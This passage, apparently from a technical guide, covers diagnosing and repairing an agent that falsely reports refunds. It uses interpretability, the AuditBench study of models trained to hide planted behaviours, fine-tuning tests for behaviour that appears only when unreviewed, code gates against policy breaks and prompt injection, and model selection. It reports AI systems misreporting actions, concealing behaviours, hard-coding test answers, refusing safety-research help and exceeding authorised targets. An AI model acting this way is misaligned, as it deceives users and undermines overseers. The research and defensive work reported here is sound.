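Features for deception did become active after the model wrote 491. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, also associated that part of the text with deception. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" The model seems to have registered the discrepancy only after making the false report.

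The shop's agent may have a similar fault if it predicts a successful refund before the tool replies. In that case, false claims should be more common when a refund looks routine than when something in the order suggests it will fail. The shop can check this in its logs.

Anthropic used the same tools on other faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and in five transcripts the activations represented that language long before the first foreign word. The researchers also examined why the model refused reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. The refusal rate had fallen from about 60% in earlier models to 14%. When the model still refused, features for harmful requests were active before the refusal began, which suggests that it had classified the requests as harmful. These cases show that the tools can help with real faults,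 but we can't tell from them how often the tools help.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

If the false claims began after the shop fine-tuned its model, the engineers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They can run the same text through both, list the features whose activation changed most, and test each feature by steering.

OpenAI did this with models fine-tuned on bad advice. Such training can cause misbehaviour far beyond the subject of the training data. The researchers first found features that had become stronger, including some related to misaligned personas. OpenAI's later analysis, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that features related to a helpful assistant had become weaker, and that these features contributed to good behaviour. An engineer who looks only for features that fine-tuning has strengthened could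 therefore miss useful ones that it has weakened.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the largest changes may have nothing to do with the failure. Fine-tuning on refund conversations will also change features for prices, apologies and the shop's name. More varied training data will cause more of these irrelevant changes.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution starts with an undesired reply and a set of training examples, and ranks the examples by how much they contributed to the reply. A common approach compares gradients:

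influence ≈ ∇L(training example) · ∇L(reply)

A positive value means that a small training step on the example would also make the reply more likely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that this signal is noisy in large models because the effect of one example is spread across so many parameters. It proposes using gradients with respect to the activations instead.

The engineers can test the ranking by removing the 200 highest-ranked examples, retraining the model, and comparing its failure rate with that of a model trained without 200 randomly chosen examples.

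Counting where a behaviour occurs is sometimes enough to find its cause. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other traffic. A reward signal meant to identify good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and training had then spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause, so it showed the habit too.

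Sparse autoencoders can help find accidental correlations in a model's training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such a search of the data used to train the model Tulu-3. The search found that mathematics prompts in a special format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answer.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tools like these help an auditor discover a behaviour it doesn't know about in advance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

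The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. One method showed the model good examples of concealment, and the other, KTO, also penalised confessions. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, the researchers produced 56 models.

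The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and each of 13 tool configurations. These are some of the average success rates:

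| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues many pieces of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The target continues replies whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
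| The same three tools without the helper | The auditor has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The auditor can read earlier Petri audits of the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest replies | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the target's activations. They worked much better with a helper model because the auditor used them poorly without one. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it.

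The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had no KTO training. With KTO-trained targets, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. For one easy target, which was sceptical of AI regulation, an autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles reached 14, and two of the tools with helpers reached 15.

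Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between finding evidence and using it the *tool-to-agent gap*. For a model that hard-coded test answers to fake solutions, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made some targets claim faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

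A stronger auditor might use the tools better, and deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. The shop's task also differs from the one AuditBench scores, which is only to discover the behaviour. The shop already knows that its agent makes false claims and wants to find the cause.

### Fine-tuning a few parameters to reveal a hidden behaviour

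A behaviour may appear only in situations that a tester never thinks to create. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a way to detect such a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't.

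The procedure needs a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and access to the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model for about 100 steps, updating only a fraction p of the parameters.
2. At regular intervals, have a judge score how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts.
3. Repeat the training with all the parameters free to change.
4. Divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same with control models that lack the behaviour, or with control behaviours that the model is not known to have.

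The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models from their controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. When the researchers instead trained every model on every behaviour, four of the five misbehaving models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not the others. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished.

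The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. In this test, the examples were related to the hidden behaviours but did not match them exactly. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly.

One of the tests on unaltered models is especially relevant to the shop. In an earlier large prompt search, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claimed to have run code that it hadn't, but no prompt made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio in step 4 was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The shop could run the same test on the models it is considering, using examples of false refund claims.

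If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. A behaviour may also be quick to learn because it is a small change from ordinary replies, so one control behaviour is not enough. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also does not reveal the trigger, so after a positive result the shop still has to find out when its agent makes the claims.

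### Whether explanations help engineers test hypotheses

Many interpretability tools explain a single output, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. In a master's thesis, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) argues that such explanations do not directly support diagnosis. An engineer needs to form an expectation, gather evidence, compare cases and identify a recurring pattern, and highlighting a word in one false refund message does none of these things.

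Beekman built a toolkit around that process and watched eight practitioners use it. Seven ran a baseline before tuning parameters or trying deeper diagnostic methods, and all eight combined several kinds of evidence before drawing a conclusion. Six needed outside help to understand unfamiliar methods or measures, and knowing what a method measured didn't always tell them what to do next. The sessions were short and the toolkit was a prototype, so the participants might have got further with more time. Still, the auditor in AuditBench had similar trouble turning evidence into a useful hypothesis.

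Some of the methods in this section meet the objection better than highlighted words do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over many pairs of replies and then test their results by steering. The analysis of Tulu-3 looked for patterns in a whole dataset. Anthropic's work on the misreported tool result began with one transcript, but the researchers treated their first explanation, drawn from the deception features, as a hypothesis, and the next test contradicted it.

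The objection therefore applies mainly to explanations used on their own. But none of these studies measured whether engineers with access to a model's activations find and repair faults faster than engineers who only change prompts and compare outputs. The AuditBench results are a reason to start by changing prompts and comparing outputs, which takes fewer resources.

### What users of closed models can do

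A team without access to the weights or training data can still use token probabilities if the provider returns them, or otherwise ask the model to state its confidence.

The most successful AuditBench tools don't need access to the model's weights, but they do need control over the format of the conversation, which providers may not allow. For example, according to Anthropic, the API for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't let users set the first words of a reply. Some providers offer fine-tuning, and Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could adapt these services for limited-parameter tests. Until a provider does so, its customers can't choose which parameters change.

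The shop could study an open-weight model that makes the same false claims, but the cause may be different in the closed model. The shop can also send the provider a saved context that reliably produces the false claim, along with the failure rate and the results of the component swaps. The provider then decides whether to look for the cause and how much to tell the shop.

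## Repairing the behaviour with prompts, code and fine-tuning

Diagnosing the refund agent may reveal several faults, such as a tool that hides errors and a model that reports refunds it has not made. Adding a line to the prompt is the quickest fix for any of them, but often the least effective. Engineers should repair the part of the system where they found the fault.

| What the engineers found | Repair | Example for the refund agent |
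|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the prompt prevents a forbidden action | Enforce the limit in code | The refund program rejects any unapproved refund over €100 |
| A tool hides its failures, or its description is vague | Correct the tool's reply or description | The reply reads "rejected, no money moved" |
| The harness leaves out information the model needs | Change what goes into the context | Each request lists the refunds already made on the order |
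| An instruction is missing or harmful | Change the prompt | The prompt explains what to tell a customer after a failed refund |
| The model sometimes makes errors that the records reveal | Add a check while the product runs | Code compares each refund message with the payment record before sending it |
| The model lacks a skill, or has a habit that no prompt removes | Fine-tune the model or replace it | Training examples show honest replies to failed refunds |

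A fault in the harness can look like a problem with the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) found that in 45–67% of episodes, across three models, small agents repeated a question the user had already answered. The repetition disappeared once the harness showed each agent its earlier question.

Repairing only the prompt can miss most of the possible improvement. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that repairs any part of a harness. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, HarnessFix raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 43.3% to 61.7%, while a version that could change only prompts raised it to 50.6%. On three other benchmarks, the prompt-only version added 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points and the full system added 6.3 to 12.0.

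### Why the refund limit belongs in code

A model follows an instruction in its prompt with some probability. If the refund agent obeys the approval rule 99% of the time and customers ask for 500 refunds over €100 a month, the shop will pay about five of them without approval. Customers can also argue with a model, and a forwarded email can contain text that misleads it. A check in the refund program reads only the records, so arguments have no effect on it:

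allow the refund ⇔ (earlier refunds on the order + this refund ≤ €100) or (a human has approved this refund and the approval is unused)

The sum in the first condition catches two payments of €70 on the same €140 order. Engineers can test this code with fixed inputs, and it will work the same way after the shop changes models.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared putting a policy only in the prompt with enforcing it in code, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. When the policy was only in the prompt, 66.3% of an airline agent's state-changing calls and 30.8% of a retail agent's broke it. With a gate (code that checks each call before it runs), the rates were 2.6% and 6.9%, and task success did not fall. The airline result depends heavily on how strictly one reads the rule about customer confirmation. On a looser reading, the rate without the gate was 36.8%, but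 the gate still cut violations 14-fold.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a stricter gate. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The harness intercepts the refund call before it reaches the payment system.
2. The gate looks up the order, earlier refunds and approvals in the shop's own records. It ignores any claim in the conversation that a manager has approved the refund.
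3. It allows the call only if a rule permits it, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. Missing or malformed data blocks the call.
4. It records an allowed call before the payment program runs.
5. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent which rule failed and how to meet it.

Recording the call first prevents a double payment. If the payment goes through but the reply times out, the gate treats the refund as used and blocks a second attempt until someone finds out what happened.

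Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in the proof-checking language Lean and proved that the gate applies them correctly. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the shop's policy, so a person still has to check that. In tests with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, agents without the gate executed at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls. When it also gave the reason, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without a gate. Agents given the reason also had fewer calls blocked (719, compared with 983).

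The shop should therefore keep the €100 limit in the prompt as well. An agent that knows the limit can ask for approval first and explain the delay to the customer.

### Faulty gates and failures that gates miss

A gate can block legitimate work, especially if a language model drafted its rules. In one draft Yu and colleagues examined, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could get past the login. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. The researchers' automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for faults of this kind.

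Some bad rules pass such checks. One rule looked sound but blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had ended successfully. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying old transcripts through the gate. The shop can do the same before it switches on a new rule. Someone should read the blocked calls, because an agent can break a rule in a run that still ends well, so some of the blocks may be correct.

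A gate can also be safe because it permits very little. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the gate let agents read data but not change it. Direct attempts to hijack the agents with hostile instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%.

A gate on tool calls cannot stop the agent from writing "I have refunded €80" when it has made no call. To prevent that, the shop can run its check for false refund reports on each message before it goes out. The check compares the message with the payment record. If they don't match, the harness holds the message back, shows the model the discrepancy and prompts it for a new reply.

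Other rules, such as a requirement to confirm the amount before paying, depend on what the customer has said. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that one existing kind of generated code guard cannot check such rules because it has no access to the conversation. PolicyGuard instead has a language model read the dialogue before each state-changing call. Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design and found that it made simulations take 74% longer on average.

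A team can also train a model specifically to check calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this and reduced the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with putting the policy in the prompt alone. More than half of the attacks that had worked against the prompt would still get through, so a trained guard is a poor substitute for code where the rule is as simple as a spending limit.

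### What prompt changes can repair

Prompt changes work well when the model can do the task but lacks information about what the product's owners expect. When Shbita and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt for the Mermaid diagram task, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose from 64.63 to 80.58, and Granite-3.3-8B's rose from 46.96 to 73.90.

They also worked on an agent that diagnoses faults in server software and had been inventing the names of components and tool calls. Clearer tool descriptions and constraints in the prompt reduced this. On a scale where 6 meant no improvement and 9 meant complete success, the score for one incident rose from about 6 to 8, another rose from 7 to 8, and a third stayed at 6. The team also adjusted how the model selected words and did some fine-tuning, so the prompt changes may not account for all of the improvement.

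Prompts are less reliable for outright bans. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, an agent used a dash in a cover letter although its prompt banned dashes. The fix was an automatic check that rejects letters that contain a dash. When another agent kept overestimating how long tasks would take, the fix was a new prompt rule stating the normal range, since a program can't easily tell whether an estimate is sensible.

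An instruction can even make a fault worse. Zavattari and colleagues also studied agents that asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one matched the request. In every repetition of the experiment, adding an instruction to the system prompt increased the amount of human correction the agents needed. In four of the five model families, the model's activations represented the request as clear, so a repair aimed at detecting ambiguity would have targeted a step that already worked.

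### GraphQL and the glass-ceiling test

Sometimes a prompt helps a little and then stops helping. Shbita and colleagues asked Granite-3.1-8B to turn ordinary questions into GraphQL, a language programs use to request data. They ran each query against a database to see whether it returned the right result.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | about 20% |
| Improved prompt | 27% |
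| Fine-tuning on about 10,000 GraphQL examples | about 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed into about a million general and technical ones | 60% |

Before the real fine-tuning, Shbita and colleagues ran what they call a glass-ceiling test. They added the evaluation questions and answers to the training data, trained a copy of the model and tested it on the same questions. The copy scored 96%, and they concluded that the original model had failed because its training contained too little GraphQL.

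The copy had already seen the answers and could have memorised them, so its 96% score doesn't measure how well the model writes GraphQL. The model's real accuracy after fine-tuning was 50% or 60%. A low score on this test would have been more informative, because it would have suggested that the model was too small, the inputs were too long or the training setup was broken, and that collecting more examples would waste money. Engineers should discard the copy after the test and keep the evaluation questions out of all other training.

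The average also doesn't show where the remaining failures are. After fine-tuning on GraphQL alone, accuracy ranged from 82.71% in the easiest of six query categories to 11.11% in the hardest, so the next batch of examples should focus on the harder categories. Mixing in general data added ten points, but some of that gain may have come from training on about a hundred times as many examples, because Shbita and colleagues do not report a model trained on the general data alone.

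Good training data can take a lot of work to produce. People made and checked most of the GraphQL collection by hand, which took about 1,200 hours for nearly 12,000 examples, or about six minutes each.

### Finding the pattern missing from the training data

In code infilling, a model receives the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. Granite-3.3-8B's answers were largely correct but often had the wrong indentation, which can stop a Python program from running. Shbita and colleagues traced the errors to the training examples, which had been cut at logical boundaries in the code, so the missing part rarely contained any indentation for the model to learn from.

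More examples cut in the same way would have left out the same cases. The researchers instead cut the code at random points and trained on about 350,000 new examples in several languages. The share of single-line gaps that the model filled correctly on the first attempt rose from 15% to 72%. For gaps of several lines it rose from 6% to 45%, and for randomly chosen spans from 1.5% to 56%. The first figure in each pair seems to come from the version of Granite tuned to follow instructions, while the retrained model started from the untuned version, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable.

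Their work on date questions shows how a model's failures can guide the creation of new training examples. They grouped Granite's mistakes into patterns such as confusing BC with AD, being off by one day and miscalculating days of the week. Two larger models then generated 72,000 examples from these patterns. The researchers kept an example only if the larger models agreed on the answer, Granite got it wrong, and a judge rated the reasoning at least 7 out of 10. Training on the remaining 15,910 examples raised accuracy on date arithmetic from 38% to 60%.

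Choosing examples by difficulty alone worked poorly. When the researchers kept every example that Granite got wrong and skipped the other two filters, overall accuracy rose to 51%, but accuracy on comparing dates fell from 84% to 63%, whereas it rose to 93% with all three filters. Hard examples probably include many with incorrect reference answers, so Granite may have been marked wrong on some that it answered correctly.

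### Turning the shop's failures into training examples

Suppose the shop has corrected its tools and prompt, but the agent still makes false refund claims. It could prepare its training data as follows:

1. Group the failures by trigger. Of 40 false claims, 25 might follow a timeout and 15 a rejected card.
2. Look through the existing training data for what is missing. Perhaps every refund in it succeeds.
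3. Generate conversations that fill the gap, with different products, amounts, error messages and ways of asking.
4. Add similar conversations in which the refund succeeds and the agent correctly confirms it.
5. Compare every generated reply with the payment record that belongs to it, and discard any that disagree.
6. Set aside some groups of failures, with everything generated from them, for testing.
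7. Train on the rest together with general examples, then retest the false claims and all the other properties.

Without the successful refunds, the model could learn to deny every refund. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) warns that a fix learned only from variants of the failure may apply too broadly or work only on the original example. The system it describes also checks that each generated example is valid and tests the intended weakness.

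As with the labelled traces for a judge, all variants of one failure have to stay in the same set. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that follows this rule for a model that reads text in images. The developers analyse failures only from the training set. They test each new data recipe on a fixed set of hard cases and check whether the model has got worse at anything else.

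Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills it had. Shbita and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models did about as well as before on general benchmarks, but they don't publish the scores. General benchmarks also wouldn't show whether the refund agent still asks for approval, so the shop has to test that itself.

### Automatic repair from a diagnosis

Some systems generate a patch directly from a failed trace. Ma and colleagues built FlowFixer to do this for workflows that users assemble from ready-made blocks on platforms such as Dify and n8n. After identifying the faulty block, FlowFixer selects one of 16 root causes, each linked to a general repair strategy. For example, the strategy for a badly written prompt is to make its constraints clearer, and the strategy for a wrong output format is to add validation. FlowFixer then builds a patch by inserting,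 removing, replacing, appending or swapping parts of the workflow.

FlowFixer checks the patched workflow's structure, and whether the patch addresses the diagnosed cause, before running the workflow. In one case, a question-answering assistant crashed on badly formatted input. The first patch added a block to check the input, but left the next block connected to the old starting point. FlowFixer rejected that patch without running it, and the second patch connected the blocks correctly. Overall, FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of failures, compared with 59.4% for the best of six other systems.

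HarnessFix, by Chen and colleagues, repairs the harness, which is the code around an agent. It changes the code only after it finds a pattern of failures, because a single failure may be an accident. It combines diagnoses that share a cause, selects from a fixed list of repair types and records which files the patch may change. One of its cases closely resembles the false refund. An agent tried to request a payment but left out the recipient's email address. The harness hid the resulting error and recorded the step as a success, so the agent declared the task complete although no payment request existed. The planned repair made errors visible and required the harness to find the payment request before accepting the task as complete.

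HarnessFix then tests the patch on separate tasks and accepts it only if the target fault becomes less common and few other tasks get worse. Without that acceptance test, its success rate on GAIA was 55.6% instead of 61.7%. When it could edit the harness freely instead of choosing from its list of repairs, the rate was 50.6%. The repaired harness also raised four other models' scores by 5.5 to 9.5 points, so the faults were not specific to GPT-5 mini.

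### Side effects of repairs

A repair can remove a symptom without fixing the fault. For example, the shop could delete every sentence containing "refunded" from the agent's messages, and false refund claims would nearly vanish. But customers whose refunds failed would still not have their money, and the agent would no longer tell customers about successful refunds. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that correct an agent only while it runs. After a repair, the shop should retest for false claims and also check that each valid request ends in exactly one correct refund.

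A repair can also fit the tests too closely. FlowFixer accepts a patch when the workflow runs successfully on the original test inputs, and it doesn't use a separate set of cases to check for new failures. A workflow that fails only some of the time can also pass a rerun without any repair. Some of FlowFixer's successes may therefore be due to chance, although the same is true of the systems it outperformed.

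Repairs written by a model often change unrelated behaviour. *Harness-R1* (2026) gave Gemini-3.5-Flash full evidence of an agent's failures on simulated household tasks and let it edit the agent's harness. The agent's success rate fell from 41.6% to 35.4%. Of 39 working patches, 21 did harm and 12 helped. The worst patch forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before it had collected the second, and successes on a batch of ten tasks fell from seven to none. The rule also overrode decisions the agent had been getting right, although the diagnosis behind it had sounded plausible.

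*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code after seeing one of its failures. A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each version attempted each task only once. The edits were no more likely to repair the failure that had prompted them (8.3%) than the agent's other failures (11.6%).

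In a separate experiment by He, small models revised their own instructions. The revisions raised the overall score when the instructions contained a planted error that caused many failures, but lowered it when the instructions were sound, mostly because the models rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of answers. An engineer who edits the refund agent's prompt after every complaint could make the agent worse in the same way.

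Fine-tuning can also undo an earlier repair. When Zavattari and colleagues trained one model on corrected replies to stop its needless questions, the training brought back the repeated questions that the harness repair had eliminated. Training only the layers involved in the decision worked better for that model but worse for three others. The researchers twice proposed a rule for predicting which method would suit a model, and both rules failed on new models.

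He recommends reporting three results separately: whether the original failure is gone, whether related failures have become rarer, and how many held-out cases the repair fixed minus how many it broke. For the refund agent, these could be false claims after a timeout, false claims after a rejected card, and the net change across the rest of the test suite. The engineers should measure all three again with every repair in place, because Yuan and colleagues found that some changes have an effect only in combination.

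Old repairs need retesting too. Huo and colleagues warn that agents which store lessons from past failures can accumulate bad ones that contradict each other, and the same can happen to a prompt that engineers have added to for a year. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a simple check in which the tester makes two copies of the project as it stood just before a fix, adds the fix to one, and gives an agent the same task in both. If the shop does this with a new model and the two copies behave alike over enough runs, it can probably remove the prompt line. It should keep the €100 limit in code whatever the result.

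## Choosing a model that meets stated requirements

Sometimes the best fix is to switch models. If the refund agent still makes false claims after the engineers have corrected its tools and prompt, they can fine-tune the model or look for one that makes fewer false claims. Published rankings mostly compare models on general ability, so the shop has to measure for itself how often each model makes false claims about refunds.

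### Limits and preferences

A limit is a requirement that no other advantage can outweigh, such as "the agent makes a false refund claim in at most 1% of conversations". A preference is a quality the shop would trade against others, such as speed. If the team put both into one weighted score, a low price could make up for false claims. It can keep them apart like this:

1. Write down each limit, with a number and a test, before seeing any results.
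2. Run every candidate inside the actual product, with the shop's harness, tools and documents.
3. Discard each candidate whose upper confidence bound exceeds a limit.
4. Compare the rest on quality, cost and speed.
5. Test the winner again on fresh cases.

Some rules about money don't need a limit on the model. The refund program blocks unapproved refunds over €100 whichever model the shop uses, so a model that often attempts them is inconvenient but can't issue them.

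A candidate is a model together with its settings. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses at facts it doesn't know roughly 4% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. A test result at one effort setting therefore may not hold at another.

### A worked selection with a 1% limit

Suppose three candidate models each handle 500 test conversations, in a mix that matches the shop's logs. The 95% upper bounds below are one-sided because the shop only needs to know whether a rate is too high.

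| Candidate | False claims | Upper bound | Requests resolved | Model cost per request | Typical reply time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0.8%) | 1.8% | 94% | €0.20 | 9 seconds |
| B | 0 | 0.6% | 91% | €0.12 | 12 seconds |
| C | 1 (0.2%) | 0.9% | 88% | €0.03 | 4 seconds |

Candidate A resolves the most requests, and its observed rate of false claims is below 1%. But its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, so the shop discards it.

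B and C both pass. If staff take over each unresolved request at €4 per request, B costs €0.12 + 0.09 × €4 = €0.48 per request and C costs €0.03 + 0.12 × €4 = €0.51. B's small advantage depends on resolving three percentage points more requests, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The shop could run more cases, or choose C because it is three times as fast.

The test can reject good models. With 500 runs, a candidate passes only if it makes at most one false claim, so a model whose true rate of false claims is 0.2% would fail about one time in four. If the shop prefers A for other reasons, it can test A further, but if A's observed rate stayed at 0.8%, A would need about 7,000 runs to pass.

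Testing many candidates creates the opposite risk, that a model passes by chance. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 4% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten such models passes is about one in three. The selected model therefore needs a second test.

The team should measure cost in the same runs, because models with the same token prices can cost very different amounts to run. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra's cost at 5% of Fable's on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. A model can also be too slow. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first for intelligence among 74 models, but lists an average of 44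 minutes and $26.54 per benchmark task. Those tasks are much harder than processing a refund, so the shop's own figures would be far lower.

### What a general ranking leaves out

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. One of them measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, as

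wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for the GPT-6.2 models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model and effort | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 65 | about 57% |
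| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | 4% |

The lowest-ranked model in the table guesses least, and the two highest-ranked guess most. Avoiding guesses makes up only 5% of the index, so cutting a model's guessing rate from 50% to 4% would add about two points if the index counts it linearly.

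The guessing rate also needs care, because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Fable 5.2 has a published accuracy of 79% and a published net score (correct minus wrong) of 67, so it answers 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, which is its guessing rate. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5.5 answers about 17% of all questions wrongly. Fable has a higher guessing rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Carbon answers only about 5% of all questions wrongly.

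None of these questions involves the shop's returns policy or a failed refund call. To test how often its own product guesses, the shop could ask it about details that the shop's documents don't contain and count the invented answers.

A model's score on an index also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. A month later, after the firm had changed several benchmarks, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57.

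Two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on one property. According to the Artificial Analysis summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The zero result applies only to the situations tested, and Astra did attack outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tasks.

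### When two safety rankings agree

There is also evidence that general safety rankings are informative. Sheahan and Carroll, who replayed public WildChat conversations with new models, also used these conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged any behaviour it judged misaligned in each model's replies to 10,000 prompts, without a list of categories to follow.

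Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, the automated auditor. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, calculated as

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. If there were no ties, the only difference is that one model moved two places and two others moved one place each.

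Such close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri's invented scenarios give models opportunities for deception and other serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on public chats would give useful warning of serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, common faults such as hallucination and excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, both rankings measure general quality, and their agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

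The judge may also have favoured models from its own company. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and only five of 105 pairs changed order. But that check would not reveal a preference shared by OpenAI's models. Anthropic used a better arrangement for Petri 2.0, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each judged every transcript. The shop can largely avoid the problem for false refund claims by relying on its check against the payment record.

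Agreement on overall safety doesn't fully extend to individual behaviours. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's own models separately in 18 categories, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of only 0.57. The Petri 2.0 results also varied by behaviour. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them, while GPT models took the fewest such actions.

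The shop can therefore use an overall safety ranking to decide which five models to test first, but not to show that a model makes false refund claims in less than 1% of conversations. The differences between the top few models may also be too small to matter.

### Upgrades that break what used to work

A new version of the same model is a new candidate, even if its average score is higher. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

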